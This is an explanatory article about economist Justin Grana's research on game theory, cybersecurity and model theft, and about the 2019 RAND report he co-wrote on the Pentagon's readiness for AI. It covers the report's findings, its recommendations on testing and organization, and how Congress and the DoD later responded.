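# Justin Grana's work on the Pentagon's readiness for AI and on the economics of AI and cybersecurity

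## Who is Justin Grana, and what has he written about AI?

Justin Grana is an economist and game theorist who works mainly on computer security. He also co-wrote *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a RAND Corporation report with 24 authors that assessed how well placed the US Department of Defense (DoD) was to use AI. Much of his other work consists of mathematical models in which an attacker and a defender each try to guess what the other will do.

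Game theory is the study of such situations. When Complexity Explorer (2017), the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, interviewed Grana before a course he was giving, he explained it with the example of a shop. The seller sets a price and the customer decides whether to buy. The seller's earnings depend on the customer's decision and the customer's gain depends on the price, so each must anticipate the other to choose well. The same reasoning applies to an intruder in a computer network and the analyst looking for the intruder, and Grana said he was "deeply involved" in applying it there.

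### Career

Grana studied economics and Spanish at Xavier University in Cincinnati, graduating in 2010, and received a doctorate in economics from American University in Washington in 2016, according to his July 2019 curriculum vitae. His thesis, *Behavior Based Cyber Security*, used traditional and behavioural game theory to improve the detection of attacks. Behavioural game theory drops the assumption that people always make the best choice available to them. One of his advisers was David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. Grana was a postdoctoral researcher at the institute from 2015 to 2017. He and Wolpert had already published together on auctions of air-traffic slots.

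In 2018 he joined RAND as an associate economist and began teaching game theory at its graduate school. RAND is a nonprofit that researches public policy, and its clients include government agencies, foundations and private firms. The 2019 report on AI came from RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded centre that works for the Pentagon.

According to a November 2019 biography posted by the consultancy NSI, Grana, a game theorist, was then studying whether signals help to deter cyberattacks, how rivals divide limited resources between contests, and how to protect machine-learning models from theft. He was also using the US Army's contracting data to examine how the distribution of contractors affects the Army's costs, which is empirical economics rather than game theory.

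He moved to Microsoft within the next six months. *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing* (Grana, May 2020) lists his affiliations as Microsoft and RAND's graduate school. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, March 2025) still lists Microsoft as their employer.

### Publications

His work on security, defence and AI falls into six groups:

- On intrusion detection, Grana, Wolpert and four co-authors published a method in 2016 for spotting attackers who are already inside a network, based on how probable the observed activity is with and without an attack.
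- On deterrence, he studied at RAND what a defender gains by signalling to would-be cyberattackers.
- On model theft, he wrote the 2020 paper alone, and proposed adding noise to the queries a model receives so that a thief who studies the answers learns the wrong parameters.
- On military resource allocation, he looked at what changes when competitors split their resources into smaller pieces, or into pieces that differ from one another.
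- The DoD report is the only one of these works that deals with AI policy at large.
- Since 2024 he has co-written papers at Microsoft on whether generative AI makes security and IT staff faster.

The grouping may well be incomplete. Grana's curriculum vitae ends in July 2019 and lists journal articles, conference papers and working papers but no RAND reports, so any RAND work missing here is most likely a report.

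Two further papers fit none of these groups, and they show how he works.

### Learning to act when something happens

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in a simulated world, collects rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes* (Menda, Chen and colleagues, 2017) addresses a difficulty that arises when several machines have to cooperate and their actions last for different lengths of time. Grana is the third of seven authors, and the journal version came out in 2018.

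A firefighting drone sets off for a particular fire and needs to choose again only when an event gives it a reason to, such as arriving or learning that another drone has put the fire out. Earlier methods for training teams of this kind ran the simulation in fixed time steps, so the simulator lost the order of events that fell within the same step.

That can change what the machines learn. Suppose two aircraft can each stay put or fly to one of two places, and they risk a crash if they pick the same place. If one chooses slightly earlier, the other can see the choice and go elsewhere. In a simulator with long ticks, they always choose at the same moment, and both may learn never to leave.

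The fix has two parts. The simulator jumps from event to event instead of ticking, and the learning rule takes account of how long each action lasted. Methods of this family ask how much better an action turned out than the program expected. In the modified version that surprise is

δ = r + e^(−γΔt) · V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward collected while the action ran, Δt is the time it took, γ is the rate at which later rewards count for less, and V is the program's estimate of the reward still to come. The standard rule discounts by the same factor after every action, so a ten-minute action and a ten-second one look alike to it. With Δt in the exponent they no longer do.

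The team tried this on six simulated buses running a loop of ten stops, where a bus could wait at a stop for up to 90 seconds longer than its passengers needed. Without the extra waiting, the buses bunched into a convoy, with the front bus full and those behind nearly empty. The trained policy spaced them out evenly in about 100 minutes. A simpler rule, with three carefully tuned thresholds for when to wait, also did this but took about 200 minutes.

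In the wildfire test, three aircraft had to put out nine fires. The researchers trained policies in simulators with ticks of different lengths and then tested them all in the event-driven simulator. Ticks shorter than a second did no harm, but policies trained with ticks longer than a second did much worse. The researchers traced the failure to rounding. In the coarse simulators one attempt always put a fire out, while in the event-driven one about half the attempts had to be repeated. As a check, they shortened the time needed to put out a fire from 3 seconds to 2.9999, and the one-second simulator, which had been harmless, then produced bad policies as well.

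Menda and colleagues say they designed this experiment to bring out the problem, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Their argument against using very short ticks applies more generally. To keep the chance of two events sharing a tick below 10%, the tick has to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of machines raised to the power 2.2. Computing time grows at the same rate, while the number of events often grows only in proportion to the number of machines.

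This is the closest Grana has come to mainstream AI research, and it involves little economics. But it does reflect his own interest in timing. The Army Research Office and NASA funded him to work on "event-driven game theory", and in the 2017 interview he described a project on how hard employees work when their boss can check on them only occasionally.

### Paying to change the rules

Wolpert and Grana (2019), in *How Much Would You Pay to Change a Game before Playing It?*, asked how much a player should be willing to spend to change a game before it starts. A firm does this publicly when it lobbies for a new regulation and privately when it bribes an official. The Santa Fe Institute's plain-language account, *How much would you pay to change a game before playing it?* (2019), uses the example of a baseball manager who can pay off the umpires. The value of the bribe depends on whether the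 opposing manager can see the payment.

Wolpert and Grana split the value of a small rule change into separate effects. The first is the direct effect on the player's payoff if everybody goes on playing as before. The second is the effect of the player's own adjustment to the new rules. If the other players can see the change, their adjustment adds a third effect.

For a perfectly rational player, the effect of the player's own adjustment is zero, because the player was already using the best available strategy and a very small move away from it barely changes the payoff. (Economists call results of this sort envelope theorems.) Players who make mistakes were not using the best strategy, so their adjustments matter, and a change that makes later decisions easier may be worth paying for for that reason alone. As Grana put it, players "will consider how difficult their future decisions will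 be."

One odd result is that in certain games a player would have to be paid to accept a change that leaves the player better off. This can happen when the change hurts the player directly and helps only because rivals respond to it. If the rivals expect the player to have bought the change but cannot see whether that happened, they respond either way, so the player does best by not buying it. If they can see the purchase, the problem goes away because their response depends on it.

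Wolpert and Grana let players make mistakes during the game but, for simplicity, treat the player who decides whether to pay as fully rational at that moment. A reader might question this assumption because it means the player foresees future mistakes perfectly, which people who make mistakes seldom do.

None of this work is about AI, but Grana also considers who can observe what, and what that information is worth, when he writes about cyberattacks and stolen AI models.

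### What "AI economics" means here

Grana's work on the economics of AI comes in two kinds, both smaller in scale than the forecasts of jobs, wages and growth that the phrase usually suggests. None of the works named here contains such a forecast.

One concerns incentives. In the 2020 paper on model theft, Grana began by asking why anybody would steal a model they can already use for a fee. A thief who has the parameters can stop paying for each query and can keep sensitive data at home instead of sending it over a network. Sometimes the parameters are also valuable in themselves. For example, a service that predicts whether a person will buy a product after seeing an advertisement contains an estimate of how much the advertisement raises sales. A firm thinking of buying advertising would want that estimate even if it never made a prediction.

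Grana's other kind of work, from his years at Microsoft, measures productivity. With James Bono and Alec Xu, he wrote *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), which compares how quickly security teams resolved incidents with and without generative AI. Adoption was associated with a 30.13% fall in the average resolution time. They warned that they could not establish cause, since firms that adopt such a tool early may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. A better-staffed team, for instance, might have sped up anyway. Microsoft's product blog was less careful, citing a study as showing that its Security Copilot "reduced" resolution time by 30%. The follow-up by Bono and colleagues found improvements on four more measures, including how often teams had to reopen an incident, and repeated the warning about cause.

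Random assignment deals with that objection, and Bono later ran two trials that used it. Grana is not an author of either paper, but the acknowledgments in both name him as a contributor. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 security analysts a queue of suspicious emails, and some of the analysts had help from an AI agent that sorted the mail. Assisted analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no errors, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. With a less accurate agent and more malicious mail, the figure fell to 3.1. Most of the gain came from not having to look at mail the agent had cleared. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested 162 administrators who manage access to company systems, and found that those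 with an agent's help were 48% more accurate and took 43% less time.

In the phishing trial, when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Bono takes this as a reason not to have people review mail the agent has cleared. It seems at least as natural to read it as a warning that human review is weakest when the agent has made a dangerous mistake.

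All of these authors worked for the company that sells the tools. The studies measure speed and accuracy on particular tasks, not whether a faster team ends up smaller or just handles more incidents, so they can't replace research on employment. Other researchers cite the 2024 paper in *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of when security teams should adopt language models.

### How far the Pentagon report is Grana's view

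Grana's name is sixth of the 24 on the DoD report, probably because of alphabetical order rather than seniority. The first three names are Danielle Tarraf, William Shelton and Edward Parker. The next eight, with Grana third, run alphabetically from Alkire to Wyne, and the remaining thirteen form a second alphabetical list. The order most likely reflects three leaders, a core team of eight that included Grana, and a wider group of contributors.

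The team lists game theory among its skills but does not say who wrote which part. Tarraf and colleagues drew their conclusions from about a hundred interviews, six historical case studies, a literature review and their own expertise, not from a model that could be traced to a particular author. They also used an analysis of DoD spending on AI that RAND did not publish. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sponsored the work, although RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions.

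Grana put his name to the report's judgement that the DoD's position in AI was "significantly challenged", but crediting him with any single recommendation, including those on testing and safety, would be a guess.

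## How ready for AI did the 2019 report find the Pentagon, and what did it recommend?

Congress ordered the study behind that judgement. Section 238(e) of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018, gave the DoD's senior official for AI a year to review advances in AI and the department's "competitiveness" in it. The official also had to advise on organization, talent, data and research. In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), asked RAND to do the work. The DoD had set up the JAIC that year as its focal point for AI.

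The congressional staff who had drafted the law told the team in January 2019 that they wanted an independent look at whether the DoD itself was in a position to build and buy AI. They already had plenty of reports on what the technology might do, and thought some "myth busting" would be more useful. Tarraf and colleagues therefore left out rival countries, even though "competitiveness" suggests a comparison with China or Russia, and did not try to say which uses of AI the DoD should pursue. They also left out ethical principles, at the sponsor's request, because an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, was already drafting some.

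That left the question of how well placed the DoD was to build or acquire, test, field and sustain AI "at scale", meaning throughout the department and not just in pilots and demonstrations. The team called this the DoD's posture and divided it into six dimensions:

- **Organization** covers strategy, money, and who has authority over what.
- **Advancement** is research, prototyping and testing.
- **Adoption** is buying, fielding and maintaining the technology, and changing doctrine and procedures to make good use of it.
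- **Innovation** covers the department's internal culture and its ways of bringing in outside ideas.
- **Data** includes the rules for collecting and using data, and the storage, computing and networks they need.
- **Talent** is finding, keeping and developing skilled people.

Only the data dimension is specific to AI. The congressional staff had asked for a framework that would also work for other technologies.

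### How the team gathered its evidence

The team had about nine months. It held 68 interviews in the federal government (59 of them in the DoD), 25 in industry and nine at universities. The companies included arms manufacturers, consultancies, investment banks, hospitals and technology firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. The team chose banks because, like the DoD, they use AI for many purposes, and hospitals partly because they too run a patchwork of computer systems from different contractors.

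Four of the six historical case studies covered the DoD's experience with AI, software, cyber operations and drones. The fifth covered the "offset strategy" of the 1970s, which used stealth and precision weapons to make up for larger Soviet forces. The sixth covered Big Safari, an Air Force office that adapts existing aircraft for reconnaissance at short notice.

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a program to build computers that could see, hear, talk, plan and reason, and tied the research to particular military projects. The goals were far too ambitious, and some of the planned applications were impossible with the technology of the day. Tarraf and colleagues concluded from this that the DoD should not try to force progress by scheduling when immature technology will enter service.

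Outsiders cannot check the last strand, the unpublished review of AI spending.

### Three classes of military AI

How soon the DoD can use AI depends on what it wants the AI to do. Tarraf and colleagues sorted military uses by four factors: how much the DoD controls the environment, how much data, computing power and bandwidth are available, how quickly the AI must answer, and how bad a failure would be.

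A program that helps manage personnel records, for example, runs inside the United States on the department's own systems, where conditions are fairly stable. Data and computing power are available, or could be if the DoD paid for them. An answer within hours or days is soon enough, and a clerk can correct any record the program gets wrong.

A program that spots missile launchers in satellite images during a battle is at the opposite end of the scale on every factor. The enemy will hide the launchers and may try to fool the software. Training images may be scarce, and the link to a distant data centre may be slow or down. The program's answer is useless once the launcher has moved or fired, and a mistake can get people killed.

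Tasks in very different settings can look technically the same to a user. The team compared finding launchers in battle with recognizing cats in pictures from the web, which a person could do from a desk in the Pentagon. Both are image recognition, but in 2019 software could recognize the cats and perhaps could not find the launchers.

The four factors are independent in principle but tend to move together in practice. That let the team reduce them to three overlapping classes, each with a forecast:

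| Class | Examples | Typical conditions | Expected use at scale, counting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Personnel, finance, health records | Controlled setting, ample resources, slow tempo, recoverable failures | Up to five years |
| Mission-support AI | Analysing drone video, planning logistics | Between the other two | Five to ten years |
| Operational AI | Air defence, ships' combat systems | Hostile setting, scarce resources, fast tempo, grave failures | More than ten years |

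The forecasts assume that the DoD started investing adequately in all three classes at once. They cover new systems built on recent advances, not older operational AI such as the Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis combat system, which were in service long before 2019. Tarraf and colleagues allowed for exceptions, such as electronic warfare, or any use where a failure would do less harm than having no system.

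The interviews reasonably support the order of the three classes. In 15 interviews, people with technical backgrounds said enterprise AI was closest to deployment. In three, they saw easy gains in all the classes, and nobody expected operational AI to be widely used first. The number of years has much less support, because the five-year windows come from how companies plan strategy, not from an estimate of how fast the technology would improve. The team called the result a rough rule of thumb.

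The forecasts also depend on the state of AI in 2019. The main recent advance was deep learning, in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns from large sets of labelled examples. Tarraf and colleagues thought it was brittle, because small changes to an image could make it misidentify the image, and "artisanal", because developers usually had to build a new system for each task. They doubted that reinforcement learning, which had been used to train programs that beat champions at Go, would soon be very useful outside games and simulations.

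They also noted that companies tuned their software for goals that might not suit the military. Two measures of a detector show the difference:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all targets present

Suppose an area contains ten launchers. A cautious detector raises five alarms, all correct, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. A more sensitive detector raises 40 alarms and finds nine launchers, so its precision is 22.5% and its recall is 90%. Commercial search tools tend to favour precision, because users want relevant results. An analyst looking for launchers would rather have the sensitive detector and discard the false alarms. This only works if the analyst has time to check the alarms, which is another way a fast tempo makes the problem harder.

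The report's description of AI is now badly out of date, though the researchers did warn that breakthroughs are hard to predict and that the need for huge labelled data sets might not last. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* describes the DoD bringing generative AI into work across the department, and *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) describes militaries worldwide as accelerating their investment.

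### Why the verdict was so poor

The 2019 report found the department "significantly challenged" in all six dimensions, despite "some positive signs". Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) summarized the study in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* and more bluntly called the department "poorly positioned".

On organization, the trouble was the gap between the JAIC's task and its powers. The DoD had told it to spread AI through the whole department. Other offices had to "coordinate" with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but it could neither redirect their money nor stop a project. It could keep a catalogue of what they were doing, and the researchers did not see how that would spread AI. (Breaking Defense took the $15 million for the report's only public figure on AI spending. It is the threshold for coordination.)

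In October 2019 the Pentagon named the JAIC's director as the senior official for coordinating AI. According to Breaking Defense, the center could still only offer guidance to the armed services.

Many interviewees did not know what the JAIC was for. Some saw it as a library of good practice, others as a future agency reporting to the top of the department. Its first staff were mostly officers on six-month loans, and the JAIC staff interviewed expected 70% turnover. The DoD's AI strategy set no baselines or measures of progress, so nobody could say whether the JAIC was succeeding.

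It is less clear whether the JAIC had enough money. Danielle Tarraf, the lead author, told FedScoop (*Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*) that the JAIC lacked the "authorities or resources" for its mission. But its budget was growing fast, from an initial $93 million to a request of $268 million for fiscal 2020. In the report, Tarraf and colleagues said they had no basis for judging the amount, but they criticized the lack of a long-term commitment of funds.

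The armed services had similar problems but different priorities. The Army's strategy was mainly about AI for combat, and a brigadier general led its AI task force. The Air Force concentrated on data and infrastructure, and a captain, several ranks lower, co-led its team. Neither service's published strategy included measures of progress.

The report's most concrete evidence is about data. Interviewees said that getting access to a data set could take most of a year, and working out what it meant another six months. Different systems gave leaders different values for the same fact. An Army database might list the number of tanks at a base with no indication of whether it covered working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit, or every tank on the site. Older software often kept only totals and discarded the raw records that machine learning needs. When contractors processed the DoD's data, it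 was not always clear who owned the result. Staff on two early AI projects, one analysing drone video and one predicting when equipment would need repair, named data as a main obstacle.

The DoD could not count its AI specialists because it had no job category for them. They were scattered among operations researchers, engineers, program analysts and others. One interviewee put the Army's data scientists at fewer than 500. Hiring was slow, the private sector paid more, and some interviewees thought that technical careers in the military led to few promotions. Most still believed the DoD could attract people with its mission and interesting problems.

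Officials disagreed about how serious this was. Those working on personnel policy tended to think the rules on hiring and pay were flexible enough, and saw no urgent need for change. Those who thought otherwise were closer to the technology, so they were better placed to know what skills were missing, but they also stood to gain from more staff.

The department was no better prepared in the remaining dimensions. Researchers in different parts of the department often heard of each other's work only through personal contacts, start-ups struggled with long contracting procedures, and methods for testing AI were far from adequate.

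The team judged the DoD "significantly challenged" without setting a threshold for the term and, in keeping with its instructions, without comparing the DoD with other organizations. Companies told the researchers about many of the same problems, including data confined to separate departments and specialists who left after two to four years. The verdict means that the DoD was far from ready to use AI throughout its work, but it may have been no further behind than many other large organizations.

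### What the team recommended

The report makes 11 recommendations, four strategic (S-1 to S-4) and seven tactical (T-1 to T-7). Three (S-2, T-5 and T-6) concern testing and closer contact between developers and users. The rest deal with organization, data and talent.

In S-1, their most contentious recommendation, Tarraf and colleagues called on the DoD to give whoever is responsible for spreading AI the authority and resources to do it. They offered two ways to make this change.

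Option 1 would give the JAIC power over the armed services' AI budgets and AI workforce. This would probably need Congress to act, but Congress had just broken up the Pentagon's central acquisition office and returned much of the authority over purchasing to the services, in a reform that took effect in February 2018.

Option 2 fits within existing rules. Each service would create or strengthen its own central AI organization, and the JAIC's director would chair a council with one representative from each. The council could coordinate the services' work but could not give them orders. The deputy secretary of defense can, so the director would have to persuade the deputy secretary to issue any order. Under either option, the director would get a hearing at least once a year at the forum where the department's senior civilian and military leaders advise the deputy secretary.

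The researchers also described a more modest role, in which the JAIC would set policy and standards and collect good practices. They thought this was necessary but probably not enough for rapid progress.

The tactical recommendations on organization apply whichever option the DoD chooses. T-1 is for the JAIC to write a five-year plan with a precise goal, a baseline and measures of progress, and T-2 is for each service's AI organization to do the same. The team suggested that the JAIC start with enterprise AI. It admitted that this was less exciting than AI for combat, but thought it was more likely to work and would build the data and habits needed for harder uses. T-3 is a regular review of AI investments across the department, and T-4 is a regular workshop where the people running AI projects could share their experiences, including failures.

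The drone case study gives some support to the advice on clear goals. The number of military drones rose from 167 in 2002 to more than 7,000 in 2011, and a Pentagon task force had a set target for how many combat patrols to keep in the air. But the country was also fighting two wars, and the researchers conceded that wartime pressure played a part, so they could say only that clear goals had probably helped.

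The report recommends that the DoD treat data as a critical resource (S-3) by collecting and documenting more of it and sharing it more widely while still protecting it. It also suggests releasing some data sets, though not necessarily ones about critical missions, to outside researchers (T-7). This is partly to help with recruiting, since people in industry and universities said that good data attracts good researchers.

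S-4 concerns "permeability", or making it easier to move between civilian, reserve and active-duty posts and between the DoD and outside jobs. The team thought the DoD should stop expecting AI specialists to stay for a whole career. It also wanted the department to be more open about its work, because the mission does little to attract people if employees can't talk about it.

### How far to trust the findings

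Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their study. They covered six dimensions broadly rather than in depth, though any one of them could have been a separate study. They did not interview people at the intelligence agencies or the national laboratories. In industry, they interviewed whoever agreed to talk, which may have biased the sample.

The interview method adds some uncertainty. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, hoping people would speak more freely. One researcher per dimension then sorted the notes in detail, so nobody checked whether a second would have sorted them differently. The team also had to use its own judgement when interviewees disagreed, or when most of them agreed on something the team thought was wrong.

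The case for a strong central office relies heavily on the experience of companies that had spread AI through their own organizations. One interviewee said that centralizing at the start had been key and that decentralizing too early would probably have done harm. But the team did not compare firms that centralized with similar firms that didn't. It also acknowledged that the DoD, with its historically independent services, is more like a conglomerate than a single company.

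The researchers also started from the assumption, taken from the law and the Defense Innovation Board, that AI would transform the DoD's work and that the department should adopt it widely. They did not ask whether a few well-chosen systems would be better. A reader who prefers that approach can accept nearly all the report's findings about bad data and scarce staff without accepting that the JAIC needed more power.

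Breaking Defense pointed out that Shanahan had hired RAND and that RAND's central recommendation was to strengthen the office he ran. Congress had required a report but had not said who should write it. The outlet considered RAND's work thorough and independent, but said RAND was not known for challenging the premises of the Pentagon's questions.

Several facts count against this. Congressional staff, not only the sponsor, shaped the questions and insisted on independence. The Defense Innovation Board had called for a central, well-funded AI organization before the JAIC existed. The 102 interviews extended far beyond the JAIC, and the report criticizes the JAIC's lack of a plan and the confusion about its purpose. Option 2 would also have left the services in control of their own budgets.

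RAND also had an outside reviewer, Frank Kendall, who knew the subject because he had run the Pentagon's acquisition office until 2017. But Congress then broke up that office, so he was not an obvious sceptic about central authority.

The objection is strongest against Option 1, which would have given the sponsor power over other people's money based on an analogy with private companies. It is weak against the findings on data and talent, because those came largely from people elsewhere in the DoD describing problems in their own offices, and the JAIC had no obvious interest in exaggerating them.

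## What did the report say about testing and safety, and what became of its advice?

Tarraf and colleagues judged testing most harshly, writing that verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) of AI was "nowhere close" to ensuring that the technology would perform well and safely. They were most worried about safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people. They added that nobody outside the DoD had solved the problem either.

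Verification and validation give designers reason to trust their design. Testing and evaluation let managers judge whether a system meets its requirements and users decide whether to rely on it. The DoD tested equipment during development and again under realistic conditions before fielding it, but it lacked dependable methods for AI at any stage.

In 16 of the government interviews, people with technical backgrounds said reliable testing methods did not exist. Only one interviewee thought the DoD should take more risks with AI whose safety nobody could guarantee. Another guessed that the big AI companies had better methods they kept private, but people at those companies also called testing a serious open problem. The team based its finding on this agreement and its own expertise, not on trials of particular DoD systems.

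### Why AI is hard to test

Engineers usually check safety-critical control systems by proving mathematically that they will behave as intended or by running many simulations. Proofs become unmanageable for large systems, and it is hard to know how much confidence simulation results justify. Even in ideal conditions, 3,000 runs without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Both methods also depend on a model of the world, and the system may fail in any situation the model leaves out.

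Machine learning systems need their training data checked as well as their code. A program trained on labelled pictures can fail because of the pictures even if its code is perfect, and Tarraf and colleagues noted that nobody was yet sure what verifying a data set involved. Some of their interviewees treated AI testing as a kind of software testing, which they cautioned against. Software testing is only a small part of the testing AI needs, and it is itself an unsolved problem for very large programs.

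Testing also has to continue after a system is fielded. Developers may have to retrain it every few days, or even every few hours, to keep up its performance, and two interviewees pointed out that it must be tested again each time. The researchers had in mind systems that learn only between uses, and they thought systems that keep learning while in use were still a long way off.

An enemy can exploit the brittleness of deep learning by altering images to fool the program. All eight government interviewees who discussed such attacks thought them a serious problem with no clear technical solution. One worried more about attacks that merely confuse the program than about precise tricks, because neither the operator nor the attacker can predict what a confused program will do. Good results on ordinary images are therefore little evidence of how a program will handle images chosen by an opponent.

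A commercial product may have passed all its tests without being tested in the conditions in which the military would use it. Commercial image classifiers, for example, typically need access to a data centre for retraining, which a unit in the field may not have. In 2019 it was also unclear whether artificial images could make up for a shortage of battlefield ones.

Several companies told the team that they watch a system while it runs instead of trying to prove beforehand that it is safe. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that this works only if operators notice a failure early enough, can tolerate the consequences and can take the system offline. A shop can switch off a faulty recommendation program, but a ship's crew under missile attack may not be able to switch off its defences.

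### What the team advised

Recommendation S-2 was that the DoD should work with industry and universities to advance "the science and practice" of VVT&E. The JAIC would coordinate the effort with the offices in charge of research, acquisition and operational testing, and would keep Congress informed. DARPA and the armed services' laboratories would do the basic science, while the JAIC set guidelines for the department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology worked on national standards. The team would have preferred the theory to come first, but people were already using AI, so it wanted interim guidelines.

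Recommendation T-5 is that every funded AI project include a budget for VVT&E, with money for testing facilities where a project badly needs them. The researchers called this a "forcing function" because project leaders would have to consider testing from the start. They did not suggest a minimum share, so a project could comply with a token sum. T-5 is also of limited use for the systems that are hardest to test unless S-2 succeeds, because nobody has yet invented the methods they need.

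Recommendation T-6 is for every DoD agency to connect researchers, developers and the people who will operate the technology. It overlaps with VVT&E in practice, though Tarraf and colleagues described the two as unrelated. AI development works best when users repeatedly try new versions and developers revise them, but the team found that developers and users in the DoD had little or no contact. For enterprise AI, the team suggested focus groups of staff from fields such as finance or health care. For the other classes, it suggested a unit in each service to try out new technology, from whiteboard sketches to late prototypes.

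This might also have helped win over reluctant users. The team listed distrust of AI as an obstacle to adoption but thought the distrust was justified, because the technology was fragile and no one could test it well.

None of the recommendations deals with ethics, which RAND left to the Defense Innovation Board. The DoD had asked the board for ethical principles in July 2018, and the board approved its proposals on 31 October 2019, less than seven weeks before RAND published its report. Tarraf and colleagues said only that the DoD should develop AI for military missions within principles such as the board's. In the report, safety therefore means that a system works as intended. Tarraf and colleagues did not consider which decisions a person should always make, or who is responsible when a system that works as intended does harm.

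### How the Pentagon and the press responded

Dana Deasy, the DoD's chief information officer, called the report "a thorough and thoughtful critique", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said the department would use it alongside recent reports by the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body Congress set up in 2018. His statement did not commit the DoD to any particular recommendation. A JAIC spokesman said the department had "not been standing still" since RAND began its work, and that the DoD and Congress had independently reached some of the same conclusions.

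The press focused more on strategy and authority than on testing. Inside Defense opened its story with the missing goals and the JAIC's lack of authority. Defense News' *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?* concluded that it did not. The article also covered the testing problem, and described the fact that other organizations shared it as a "silver lining". That offers little reassurance, because the department has more safety-critical systems than most organizations. Tarraf said in RAND's press release that deep learning was "not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems".

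### Congress strengthens the JAIC

Congress changed the JAIC's position about a year later, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The act's main AI provisions, archived in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), required the director to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense for two years, a period the deputy secretary could extend. The director had previously reported to the chief information officer, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The act also guaranteed the director access to the armed services' data and models and created a board of outside advisers. AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808* covers a separate power to buy technology.

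Congress gave the director a direct line to the deputy secretary, which was more than the yearly hearing RAND had proposed. But these AI provisions did not give the director control of the services' AI budgets, the central feature of RAND's more ambitious option. Congress also told the DoD to find at least five uses for existing AI in management work such as personnel, auditing and finance. This resembles RAND's advice to begin with enterprise AI.

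Congress did less on testing. It required the secretary of defense to make named officials responsible for various AI tasks, including testing, and to report regularly on AI standards. It also gave the DoD 180 days to assess whether it had the expertise to ensure that the AI it bought had been developed ethically and responsibly. The AI provisions contain nothing like T-5.

Other bodies were also pushing for the changes RAND advised, so RAND probably added weight to a change that already had support, and no clause of the act can be traced to it alone. The Defense Innovation Board had wanted a strong central organization before the JAIC existed. In mid-2020 a House subcommittee took up an amendment titled "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities*, 2020), which documents how advice from the National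 Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) could reach the bill. A House proposal in the National Security Archive would have put the JAIC under the deputy secretary and ensured its access to data, but the text does not mention RAND.

### Testing since the JAIC

In 2022 the DoD merged the JAIC into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO's head also reported to the deputy secretary at first. In August 2025 the DoD moved the office under its research and engineering chief, which undid much of what the JAIC had gained in 2021.

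The research office also lacks a full view of AI in the department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the office's work in *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the office thought it knew about only 70% to 80% of what the services were developing in AI and several other fields. In 2019, RAND had complained of a similar lack of visibility.

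The DoD has since produced guidance of the kind S-2 called for, so it has better instructions than in 2019. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises on testing AI during development. It came from the research office, not from the JAIC's successor. On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the same office describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" and says that comprehensive testing is difficult for many AI components.

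Several GAO audits cover the same topics as RAND's 11 recommendations, but none tracks the recommendations themselves. An undated report in Airforce Technology describes an earlier GAO finding that the DoD lacked guidance on buying AI. More recently, GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at the DoD and three other agencies and recommended that all four require officials to collect the lessons systematically, and the agencies agreed. In 2019, RAND had suggested a regular workshop for sharing such lessons. Officials also told GAO that early testing and continuous evaluation were a challenge. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, this is because AI systems vary widely and can be difficult to assess.

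GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) looked at the testing of weapons in general and made 13 recommendations. It found that policies for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect good practice such as involving testers early, which was also the aim of T-5. In August 2026, members of the armed services committees wrote in a letter that the DoD had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

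By then the DoD had also shrunk the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, one of the partners RAND had named for S-2. The office checks independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support. In his memo, he promised savings of $300 million a year and less "bureaucratic overhead", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of posts later rose to 45.

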